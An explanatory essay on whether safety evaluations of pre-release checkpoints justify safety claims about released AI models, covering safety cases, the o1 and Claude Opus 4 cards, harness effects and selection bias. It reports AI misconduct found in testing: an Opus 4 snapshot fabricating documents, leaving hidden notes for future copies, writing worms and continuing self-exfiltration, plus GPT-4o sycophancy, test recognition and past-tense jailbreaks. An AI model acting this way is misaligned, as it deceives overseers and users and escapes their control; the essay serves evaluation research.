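# Whether pre-release checkpoint evaluations support safety claims about shipped AI models

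## What is tested before release and what is then claimed

A pre-release evaluation is a test that an AI developer, or an outside body given access by the developer, runs on a model before the public can use it. Safety evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and for dangerous conduct, such as deceiving the user. Developers publish results at launch and cite them as evidence that the model is safe to release. But the released model often differs from the one tested. Training may have continued after the tests, the product may use different software and filters around the model, and the developer may keep changing the model, software and filters after launch. Whether the earlier results still count as evidence depends on what changed and what the developer claimed.

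### From training to launch

A language model is a network of numerical weights, which the developer sets in stages. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the usual order in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the network through further training on chosen datasets and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification, so testing starts well before the model is ready for release.

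During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints or snapshots. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how engineers manage reinforcement learning, says that engineers evaluate successive checkpoints under matched conditions, accept one, and use it as the reference for the next round. Even between such similar models, comparisons can mislead. Scores change with prompt formatting and software settings, and the average can stay steady even when a newer checkpoint fails questions that an earlier one got right. The release version is the set of weights that the developer finally ships. A near-final checkpoint is one that is tested shortly before launch but is not the release version. OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model includes results from a near-final checkpoint.

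An AI product includes more than a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The configuration is everything set around the weights. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's words), the tools, the reasoning budget (how much computation the model may use before answering), the routing of requests to different models, and the harness (software that feeds tasks to the model, runs its tool calls and manages its context). It also includes the safeguards that work outside the weights, which are monitoring and the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. Refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down harmful requests, is also a safeguard, but it is not part of the configuration because it changes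 the weights. The served model, which answers the user, consists of the weights, their numerical precision, the software and the configuration.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company evaluated several snapshots during training and based its final risk decision on the production release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Unless the card notes otherwise, the results come from the final snapshot with safeguards on. Some tests used a helpful-only model, a variant without safeguards that indicates what the model could do if its safeguards failed. The helpful-only model fell well short of the ability needed to run an autonomous influence campaign, and the fully trained model refused the task.

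Anthropic ran most of these evaluations itself. Outside testers ran some, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tested the model's hacking skills on simulated networks and examined its behaviour. Outside testers depend on the developer for access and time. A tester who needs three weeks has to start on whatever checkpoint exists three weeks before launch. Bengio and colleagues add that red teams, which simulate attackers, often miss flaws, particularly when their access or resources are limited.

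The developer then decides whether to release the model, and publishes a system card, also called a model card or model report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) defines this as public documentation of a developer's safety testing for a newly deployed model. Changes continue after release, and Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort them into changes to the model (new weights, or the same weights at lower precision), to the system (prompts, classifiers, routing, tools) and to the surface (for example, a chatbot and a programming interface that behave differently under one name). They call a change a silent update if it alters behaviour and the provider does not both disclose it and tie it to a named version and date. An undisclosed classifier change that alters behaviour therefore qualifies even if the weights stay the same.

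### Three claims and what undoes each

"The model is safe" can mean several things, and the literature on safety cases separates them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed categories of argument that Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, condensed into a sentence each. An inability argument holds that the system cannot do X even without safeguards. A trustworthiness argument holds that it could do X but consistently behaves well. A control argument holds that it cannot do X given the existing safeguards. In plainer words these are claims about capability, propensity and safeguards. (Clymer and colleagues add deference to credible AI advisers, which they reserve for much more powerful systems.)

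All three appear in the Opus 5 card. The capability claim is Anthropic's judgment that the model cannot stand in for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so it relies on real-time classifiers, access controls and a rapid response to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its refusals. It rates the risk from the model's own conduct as very low, partly because fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored in internal use included attempts to get round classifiers or network restrictions, or to reach a service illegitimately.

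A capability claim fails if the model gains ability after the test. In the standard argument of Clymer and colleagues, a red team works out how someone could cause a catastrophe with the model, designs proxy tasks that anyone following those strategies would have to master, and shows that the model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning on them. The argument also depends on the model staying incapable as it learns or as the developer modifies it during the deployment window. Another month of reinforcement learning puts that condition in doubt. A better harness can do the same without new training, since Goemans and colleagues note that tools and surrounding software can dramatically improve performance. But a new classifier does not affect a capability claim that rests on the helpful-only model.

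Further training can change a model's behaviour without changing its abilities, which can invalidate a propensity claim based on an earlier checkpoint. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment that fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores barely differed from those of their more reliable counterparts. A developer who made a similar change late in post-training and reran only the capability tests would have seen little sign of the problem.

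Claims about safeguards depend on the most components. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches an argument that a model with its safeguards does not raise the risk of large-scale harm through misuse above some threshold. Loosening a classifier can undo that argument even if the weights stay the same. Anthropic says Opus 5's cyber safeguards match those of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, except that they now let users at all access levels search for vulnerabilities in source code, while still blocking such searches in compiled programs. Anthropic disclosed this change and tested the new coverage, but a result showing that Fable 5's safeguards blocked source-code searches would not be evidence about Opus 5. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes this dependence explicit in its example of a control argument, which includes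 the premise that nobody will modify the system so that it can use its capabilities to cause serious harm.

The claims overlap more than their definitions suggest. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so further training can weaken that safeguard even if every classifier stays in place. A gain in capability can also defeat safeguards, because a control argument requires that neither users nor the model be able to evade them. This matters more as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases to rely on inability and later ones to rely mainly on something else, and the Opus 5 card's treatment of known weapons shows that this shift has begun. After such a shift, a classifier update can invalidate a safety claim that it previously could not have affected.

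### The transfer argument

Transfer is the step from a result on the tested model to a claim about the served model. In the vocabulary of safety cases it is a substitution, which Goemans and colleagues describe as turning a claim about one object into a claim about a similar object. A substitution needs a side-claim that the two are alike in the respects that matter. For a released model the whole argument runs as follows:

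1. The result is valid for the tested checkpoint.
2. The release version is that checkpoint, or is comparable to it.
3. The configuration at launch matches the tested one, or is less dangerous.
4. The tests cover the conditions in which people will use the model.
5. Therefore the safety claim holds for the served model.

"Comparable" is a term from drug regulation, where it means that the product made after a manufacturing change is similar enough to the product made before it for the earlier safety evidence to still apply.

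Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives a general test for arguments of this kind. The findings of two studies can be combined only if the studies agree on the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period, or if separate evidence bridges the difference. He warns in particular about the phrase "the model", which makes the object a developer tests and the different object a customer uses sound like the same thing. A shared product name does not establish continuity between them either. Because the period must also match, every change to the weights or the configuration after launch reopens the argument.

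Satisfying each premise separately may still not be enough. Reynolds imagines lawyers who review drafts from several AI systems and catch 90% of the defects on average. The strongest systems fail mostly by omitting a relevant authority, which reviewers overlook, and the weakest by inventing citations, which reviewers catch. The 90% average is correct, but it overstates the share of defects that reviewers catch in the strongest systems' drafts. Let *B* be a system's benchmark score, *D* the defects in the draft and *Z* the defects left after review. One may predict *Z* from *D* alone only if P(*Z* | *D*, *B*) = P(*Z* | *D*), that is, only if knowing the score adds no information about the remaining defects once the draft's defects are known. A developer could make the same mistake by measuring a classifier's catch rate on an early checkpoint's harmful answers and then applying that rate to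 a more able release version, whose harmful answers may be harder to spot.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers to state, at a minimum, which versions they tested, whether any was identical to the deployed version, and whether the deployed version's full safeguards were in place during testing. If developers tested only earlier or alternative versions, full credit requires an estimate of how much those versions differ in capability from the deployed model.

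### Why the direction of a difference matters

A safety claim sets an upper limit on risk. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as a rationale that the probability of catastrophe during the deployment window is below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1%. If tests show that the tested model's risk is at most *u*, and the served model's risk is higher by at most *m*, then the served model's risk is at most *u* + *m*. The claim holds if this sum is below the threshold. If *u* is 0.06% and the threshold is 0.1%, *m* must be less than 0.04 percentage points. A decrease in risk of any size does not weaken the claim. The margin is the largest increase that still counts as harmless, and it is fixed before testing.

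These numbers are invented, and real ones are scarce. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold for their cyber template because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a quantitative one reliably. Even without real numbers, the argument shows that "the two models are roughly the same" is a poor standard for a safety claim, because a small increase can break the claim while even a large decrease cannot.

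*STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that earlier snapshots are often less capable than the deployed model, so an old result will tend to understate the danger. One remedy is to report the highest score across several snapshots. Abraham and Bucknall observe that Anthropic has done this for some dangerous-capability figures, including variants with safeguards removed, and that such a figure does not describe the model on sale. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to know how the product behaves, but it suits an upper bound, provided that the release version is among the snapshots or is no more capable than the best of them. The method helps much less with propensity, because more training may make conduct better or worse, so the next checkpoint could behave worse than any tested so far.

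### The evaluation gap

Even if a developer ships exactly the weights and configuration it tested, the safety argument can still fail, because the tests may not have measured the right thing or covered the way people use the model. Bengio and colleagues write that performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk, a problem they call the "evaluation gap." They conclude that current methods do not reliably assess either capabilities or propensities.

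Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are named for. A multiple-choice format, for instance, lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Models can also score well and still behave badly in use. This happened with the models trained to sound warm, and with medical models that gave unsafe or ambiguous responses in a study of more than 300,000 real interactions. No test suite covers every failure; researchers got past safety training just by putting harmful requests into the past tense.

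Test results can err in either direction, so a flat discount cannot correct them. Tests often overstate how useful a system will be in ordinary work. For dangerous abilities, the worry is that a model underperforms in the test and the danger goes unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence dates from before December 2025, report that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. This test recognition, also called evaluation awareness, most directly threatens claims about a model's propensities, because a model that behaves well when it infers that it is being tested may not behave well otherwise.

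Developers have started to measure whether models recognise tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes counting how often a model called Beam states outright that it is in a test, both during safety evaluations and in deployment traffic. Except in the jailbreak evaluation, the rate was similar to the normal rate on deployment prompts. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low count does not show that the model was unaware.

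## Training that continues after the tests

The transfer argument depends on the release version being the tested checkpoint or comparable to it. That premise is harder to support whenever post-training continues during or after testing.

### What late post-training changes

Late in post-training, a developer might reward the model for following a requested format, teach it to refuse a new category of request, or train out a fault that testers have found. The base model is the network as it was before post-training. Two checkpoints with the same base model share the same pre-training and differ only in their post-training.

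Sharing a base model is weak evidence that two models behave alike. A helpful-only model and a release version can have the same base model, yet the first answers dangerous questions and the second refuses them. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 gives another example. When asked about their goals, early snapshots named goals ranging from spreading internet memes to ending human civilisation, while the final model typically named only harmless ones, such as being a helpful assistant. Anthropic describes the early snapshots as less coherent in general, so these answers may not have reflected settled aims. Still, someone who interviewed only an early snapshot would have misjudged the released model.

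For capability, a shared base model is somewhat better evidence. A few weeks of training on answer formats is unlikely to teach a model virology that was absent from its pre-training data, but it can change how much of its ability the model uses. A model that garbles its commands will fail a hacking task even if it has the knowledge to solve it, and training that fixes this will raise its score without adding to that knowledge.

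OpenAI has published figures that show GPT-4o's behaviour changing while its product name stayed the same. OpenAI (2024) compared the reasoning model o1 with GPT-4o in o1's system card in December 2024, and OpenAI (2025) compared o3-mini with GPT-4o in o3-mini's card eight weeks later. Between the two cards, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to follow an "instruction hierarchy", in which the model should put the system message above instructions from an app's developer, and the developer's instructions above the user's. The tests give the model conflicting messages from these sources. In one, the model plays a maths tutor who must not reveal the answer; in others, it must keep a phrase or a password secret.

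| Test (share passed by GPT-4o) | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System message against user | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Developer message against user | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| System message against developer | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Tutor, rule in system message | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Tutor, rule in developer message | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Secret phrase, user attack | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Secret phrase, developer-message test | 0.82 | 0.73 |
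| Password, user attack | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Password, developer-message test | 0.69 | 0.66 |

After training meant to improve all nine scores, six rose, one stayed the same and two fell. OpenAI gives no margins of error, so the falls may be noise, but the tutor score nearly doubled. A month later, OpenAI's (2025) system card for GPT-4.5 included four of these tests and repeated GPT-4o's December scores for them. A reader who knows only the name "GPT-4o" cannot tell which weights a score belongs to.

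### The o1 release of December 2024

OpenAI launched o1 on 5 December 2024 and published its system card the same day. The card opened by describing its evaluations as pertaining to the whole o1 family, and warned that numbers for the production model "may vary slightly". Fifteen pages in, at the head of the results on catastrophic risk, OpenAI added that the o1 tested there "was a near-final, post-mitigation model". ("Post-mitigation" means that it had received safety training.)

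OpenAI used those results to rate each model under its Preparedness Framework. At the time, it rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. A model could ship only if its ratings after mitigations were all medium or lower. OpenAI rated o1 medium for persuasion and CBRN threats, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy.

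Surprisingly, o1 often scored lower than o1-preview, the version it replaced. In "capture the flag" hacking contests, where the solver must find a string of text hidden in a vulnerable system, OpenAI gave the model 12 attempts at each challenge. The o1 checkpoint solved 46% of the high-school challenges, 13% of the collegiate ones and 13% of the professional ones, compared with 50%, 25% and 16% for o1-preview. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following.

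An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon then explained on social media that the company had run the preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint, which did not follow instructions as well as the released o1. Zvi Mowshowitz collected these remarks in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* and criticised OpenAI for basing the "o1" card, which was meant to check o1 for dangerous capabilities, on a substantially weaker model. He asked the company on 11 December which results described the released model, and had received no substantive answer two days later.

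On 19 December, OpenAI (2024) added a section on the scope of testing to the web version of the card. OpenAI reported that it had run its own safety evaluations (disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucination, bias), the chain-of-thought checks and the multilingual tests on the release version, while external red teamers and the preparedness team had tested the near-final checkpoint. It said that training after that checkpoint had brought "better format following and instruction following", that the base model had stayed the same, and that it had "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable".

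The new section shows that Mowshowitz overstated part of his case. He treated the refusal and jailbreak scores as results for a different model, but OpenAI had obtained them from the released one. He was right about the tests that decided whether OpenAI could ship, and the new section made the problem with those tests clearer. OpenAI had blamed the low hacking scores partly on weak instruction-following, which it then improved. A claim that o1 could not do much in cybersecurity needed an upper bound on its score, but OpenAI's own explanation suggested that the released model would score higher than the tested one.

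OpenAI might still have been right that the results were "applicable". Its risk ratings are broad, so a model could gain several points on a test without moving from low to medium. It had also tested variants without safety training and, as a precaution, given the released model the same ratings as those variants. But it published no measurement to support its judgment. OpenAI divided the tests between the two checkpoints and ran none on both, so outsiders cannot estimate how much the scores changed. It also did not say how large an increase it would have accepted. The hacking tests, at least, would have been easy to repeat, since they need a computer and a set of challenges but no human volunteers.

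Mowshowitz overstated the problem when he went further and called the old cybersecurity result completely obsolete, one that "tells us nothing". If later training did not reduce the model's abilities, the weaker checkpoint's score is a lower bound on the stronger one's score. OpenAI itself described its preparedness results as a lower bound on risk, even for the model tested. But a claim that a model is unable to do something requires an upper bound, which these results don't provide.

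METR, a research nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, was in a similar position. It tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, as OpenAI had stated in the card from the first day, though Mowshowitz presumed from the strong results that METR had tested the finished model. After METR adapted its harness to the checkpoint, the checkpoint performed about as well on long computer tasks as people with two hours per attempt. METR did not consider this a good upper bound on the model's abilities, because its first efforts at adapting the harness had already raised the score a good deal and about 70% of the remaining failures looked spurious, such as misuse of the tools provided. METR also had no information about the tool formats OpenAI had used in training. Further training that improved format-following might have removed some of those failures without any change to the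 harness.

OpenAI noted in the revised card that it had launched an improved o1 on 17 December, and that the card did not cover this version. OpenAI had therefore already replaced the release version when it explained on 19 December which checkpoint each result described.

### Repeating the tests on the final model

The card for OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3-mini, published on 31 January 2025, again lists a near-final checkpoint and a launched one. Both use the same base model, and the launched one has small post-training improvements. This time, OpenAI carried over only the near-final checkpoint's results from red teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants. It ran every other evaluation on the launched model.

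It was sensible for OpenAI to run automated tests on the launched o3-mini but keep the human testing to a near-final checkpoint, because tests with red teamers and study participants take more time and money to repeat. In the red teaming, people compared anonymous answers from three models, and third-party raters judged the near-final o3-mini safer than GPT-4o in 82.4% of match-ups. In a public jailbreaking contest that began on 4 January, attacks on the near-final checkpoint succeeded 3.6% of the time on average. On four automated jailbreak tests, the launched model matched the older o1-mini and did as well as GPT-4o or better, which is some evidence that its resistance had not collapsed in the last weeks. That evidence would have been much stronger if OpenAI had also published the near-final checkpoint's scores on those four tests. Readers could then have seen how much the late training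 changed the scores and judged whether to trust the red teaming as evidence about the launched model.

Before releasing GPT-4.5 in February 2025, OpenAI gave METR, an outside tester, an earlier checkpoint for seven days and a subset of its own results. METR ran quick experiments in a harness it had optimised for o1 and estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes, meaning that the model completes half of the tasks that take a person that long. METR's results placed the model between GPT-4o and o1, in line with the benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI itself ran its automated preparedness tests throughout training and again on the launched model.

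The shared results partly made up for the lack of a repeat test. If the internal benchmarks put the checkpoint between two known models, the results on METR's independent tasks match, and the launched model's benchmark scores have barely changed, then METR's estimate probably holds for the launched model too. The last condition is the weakest because it depends on OpenAI's own figures, and seven days is a short time to draw out everything a model can do. METR also doubted that tests after training could give more than limited assurance, and suggested testing models during development as well. This suggests that testing an early checkpoint has value beyond substituting for a test of the final model.

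### When the tested checkpoint was the more dangerous one

With o1, the worry was that the released model could do more than the tested checkpoint. With Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research found alarming behaviour in an early snapshot, and Anthropic then tried to fix that behaviour. Anthropic had hired Apollo, an outside organisation that tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the developer or user), to examine the snapshot. Most of Apollo's tests gave the model a system prompt telling it to pursue some goal "at any cost", then put it in situations where deception or sabotage would serve that goal.

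Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, and found it weaker than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems. Apollo still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, internally or externally.

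Anthropic released a later version in May 2025. It attributed Apollo's findings largely, though not entirely, to the early snapshot's excessive deference to harmful system prompts, a severe fault that Anthropic had not yet mitigated when Apollo ran its tests. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, but concluded from its own automated audits and other similar scenarios that the final model behaved roughly like other deployed models.

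The explanation is plausible, since system prompts of the "at any cost" kind are likely to expose such a fault. But the evidence that it was fixed comes from different tests, and the same card gives a reason not to assume that late repairs work. Anthropic found that once Opus 4 believed it had started copying itself off the company's servers, it would generally continue. Ordinary training had not substantially penalised this, and because Anthropic added targeted mitigations only "very late in training", the behaviour was "still largely present in the final model". In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a contributor who thought well of the card overall called it a strange choice not to hire Apollo again for the final version. The criticism is fair, because Apollo already had the scenarios and could have run them again to measure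 whether the fix had worked.

OpenAI's o3 also scored lower on release than in its preview, though on a test of ability. In December 2024, OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation announced an o3 preview's scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but had been hard for AI systems. The preview scored 75.7% within a compute limit of $10,000 and 87.5% with 172 times the compute, according to the announcement by François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder (quoted in Willison, 2024). The public o3, released in April 2025, scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

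Nobody can say how much of that drop came from training. ARC Prize lists five differences: the public o3 was a different model, accepted images, used less computing power for each answer, had no direct training on the puzzles (the preview had trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset), and had been tuned for chat and products. The comparison is also incomplete because the public o3 at its high setting answered only 37 of 100 puzzles, too few for a reliable score. The preview's 88% held as an upper limit on the public o3's score under its ordinary settings, but it would have badly misled a buyer who took it as a description of the product.

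### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, long after its launch, and the update made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed poor decisions and encouraged negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI had evaluated the update before shipping it, so the problem was not that it had tested the wrong checkpoint.

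In its own review a week after the release, OpenAI said that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's launch evaluations measured sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the positive evaluations and user response. It later said that it should have listened to the testers.

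Repeating the whole test suite on the final weights therefore protects only against the kinds of change that the suite measures. The original evaluations of GPT-4o could not have detected the fault, because later training introduced it, and the new evaluations did not test for it. A developer can honestly call late training "incremental" because no score it tracks has changed, even if something it does not track has changed a lot.

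### How much evidence shows a difference

Repeated runs of an unchanged model vary, so a difference between two checkpoints' results on the same test may not reflect a change in ability. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated cyberattack. The earlier one completed 3 of 10 runs and the later one 6 of 10. With so few runs, these results don't establish that the model's underlying success rate had doubled.

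Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. In all, 9 of the 20 runs succeeded. If both checkpoints were equally able, those nine successes would fall at random across the two groups of ten, and the probability that the earlier checkpoint gets three or fewer of them is

P = [C(10,0)·C(10,9) + C(10,1)·C(10,8) + C(10,2)·C(10,7) + C(10,3)·C(10,6)] / C(20,9) = 31,060 / 167,960 ≈ 0.185,

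where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A gap at least as large in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37. Two identical checkpoints would differ by this much more than a third of the time. The samples alone do not establish that the later one was better, although someone who knows that Anthropic had trained it further has other reasons to expect so.

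Ten runs of each checkpoint also do not establish that the two were alike, which a safety claim requires. A rough 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from 12 percentage points higher for the earlier checkpoint to 72 points higher for the later one. The old result carries over only if the increase in risk stays below a margin fixed in advance, and so few runs could not have shown that for any margin a regulator would take seriously. A tester would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, and more to rule out a smaller rise. A report of "no significant difference" between two checkpoints after a handful of runs therefore mostly reflects the small size of the test.

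### Choosing a checkpoint by its test results

Developers use tests to measure a model, but also to decide what to train next and which checkpoint to ship. For Opus 4, Anthropic ran most of its catastrophic-risk evaluations on many snapshots, and its safety specialists passed their findings to the fine-tuning team, who improved later versions. If a developer keeps training until a checkpoint passes and then ships it, the released checkpoint will always have passed, so its good results are weaker evidence than they seem. The training may have fixed the fault, or it may have taught the model to behave well only in the testers' scenarios. The checkpoint may also have passed by luck, or because it could recognise tests and hide bad behaviour.

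Luck alone can do a surprising amount. Imagine eight checkpoints that all give a harmful answer to 5% of harmful prompts. The developer tries 200 prompts on each and releases the one with the fewest failures. A single measured rate has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.54 percentage points. The lowest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.42 standard errors below the mean, so the winner is expected to measure

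5% − 1.42 × 1.54% ≈ 2.8%.

The exact binomial calculation gives 2.9%. The developer would publish a failure rate little more than half the true one without improving anything or lying. If it had promised to release no model that failed more than 3% of the time, one such checkpoint would have about a 12% chance of meeting that limit in testing by luck, but the chance that at least one of the eight would meet it is about 65%.

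The example assumes that the checkpoints are equally safe and that their errors are independent. Real checkpoints differ, so the one with the best score is usually somewhat safer than the rest, and luck explains only part of its lead. If all eight fail on the same few prompts, their scores rise and fall together, and choosing the best score introduces less bias. The bias disappears only if the developer ignores the score when choosing or retests the chosen checkpoint afterward.

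Measuring again is easy in principle. If the developer tests the chosen checkpoint on 200 new prompts, its expected failure rate is 5% again. The new prompts must have played no part in training or in the choice of checkpoint. If the checkpoint fails and the developer trains it further and tries the same prompts again, they have become part of the selection. New prompts of a familiar type also can't show whether good behavior extends to other kinds of scenario, since a model that has learned to behave well only in the familiar kind will still pass. A convincing final check needs some scenarios that differ in kind from everything the developer used in training or selection.

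Early testing is still useful because it gives developers time to fix the faults they find. The self-copying behaviour in Opus 4 shows the drawback of acting late. Earlier snapshots can also provide evidence that the final one cannot, because a model that learned to hide a bad tendency during training might well have hidden it poorly at first. Early tests help find problems but are poor evidence that the release version is free of them, so a developer who has relied on them needs separate tests of that version.

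### Reporting the highest score

Using results from several checkpoints can make an assessment of dangerous capabilities more cautious. Anthropic found that some Opus 4 snapshots did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, and others on hacking or autonomy. The newest snapshot was therefore not always the strongest in every field, and a developer who tested only that one could have underestimated what the model might do. Anthropic based its decision on a capability report that included the scores from every snapshot tested, including helpful-only ones.

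Random variation now has the opposite effect. If each of the eight checkpoints in the example can complete 5% of dangerous tasks, the highest measured rate will be a little over 7%, and a developer who reports it will overstate the danger. That is safer than understating it. But the maximum is an upper bound only if late training has not raised the release version's rate above that of every checkpoint tested. This was in doubt for o1, and scores from before its instruction-following improved could not have settled it. The highest score will also be too low if a poor harness held back every checkpoint.

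A more fundamental problem with applying the method to propensity is that bad conduct has no limit that a tester can approach. With ability, a tester can try to reach the limit by removing refusals, fine-tuning on the task and allowing many attempts, and can then argue that users are unlikely to get more out of the model. Conduct depends on the situation, so a checkpoint that never deceives anyone in one set of scenarios may do so in another. Further training can also make conduct worse, as it did with GPT-4o.

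Developers do not treat the worst result from any checkpoint as a limit on how badly the shipped model can behave. Apollo found a higher rate of strategic deception in the early snapshot of Opus 4 than it had seen in any other frontier model, and by that measure the model should not have shipped. Anthropic set the result aside because it believed it had since mitigated the main cause. A developer may reasonably do that, since a fault that has been fixed should not count against a model. But the case for release then depends on how the final weights behave, which only tests of those weights can show.

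## Prompts, tools, reasoning budgets and safeguards

A developer can ship the same weights it tested and still offer a product that can do more, or behaves worse, than the model did in testing. The transfer argument therefore also requires the launch configuration to match the tested one or be less dangerous. Besides numerical precision, at least six parts of a configuration can differ, and a single change can strengthen one safety claim and weaken another. Web search, for example, can make a model's answers more accurate, but it also gives attackers a way to feed the model instructions.

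### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports the scores of OpenAI's flagship model on two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, carried forward only the notes Astra selected. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long.

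| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. Switching from the Standard harness to the other raised the score by 80.5 points at low effort but by only 36 at maximum effort, because effort mattered a great deal on the Standard harness and hardly at all on the other. A tester therefore cannot measure the effect of each setting separately and add them up. The Standard harness scored 17.5% at low effort, and raising effort to maximum added 45.2 points. Adding both that gain and the 80.5 points from switching harness to 17.5% would predict a score of 143%.

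At maximum effort, the higher-scoring Provider Adapter run cost $17,332 and the Standard run cost $26,098, so a tester can't assume that the most expensive run shows the most ability.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already reported the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use these settings because its own products do. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support this finding.

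ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses, one to compare developers on equal terms and the other to show what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Either is reasonable as long as scores from one aren't compared with scores from the other. The Next Web, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, mixed the two harnesses, and admitted that it had printed the comparison too.

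A claim that a model cannot do something should be tested with the best harness a user could plausibly build. The developer's production settings are the minimum for such a test, since people who use the model through an API can write their own software around it. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a dangerous skill, and its games are long enough that forgetting hurts performance, so the harness would probably matter much less on a test of short biology questions. But breaking into a network is also a long task, so the harness could matter there too. A safety team that saw only the 17.5% result and concluded that Astra was bad at learning unfamiliar systems would have been badly wrong.

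The effect on behavior is harder to predict. A model that remembers more of a conversation may follow the user's restrictions for longer, or it may persist with a bad plan for longer. Propensity tests therefore need to be repeated after the harness changes, even if the change only improves the model's memory.

### Reasoning budgets and "pro" models

Using more computing at the time of use generally makes a model more capable, but not at every step. On the Standard harness, Astra did worse with low effort than with none. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability before release, it allowed 50 million tokens (words or fragments of words) per attempt on narrow tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that performance was still rising at those limits. The scores were therefore lower bounds on the model's ability.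 AISI has since reported that raising such limits also changes how fast the best models seem to be improving.

OpenAI also sells "pro" versions of its reasoning models, which use the same underlying model with parallel test-time compute, working on several attempts at a problem at once. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI called the ordinary model's safety results "strong proxies" for the pro setting and did not repeat those tests. It made an exception for biology because parallel compute can raise some scores and the ordinary model was already near OpenAI's "High" threshold, the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The exception was justified, since even a small increase matters so close to a threshold. OpenAI treated both settings as High as a precaution.

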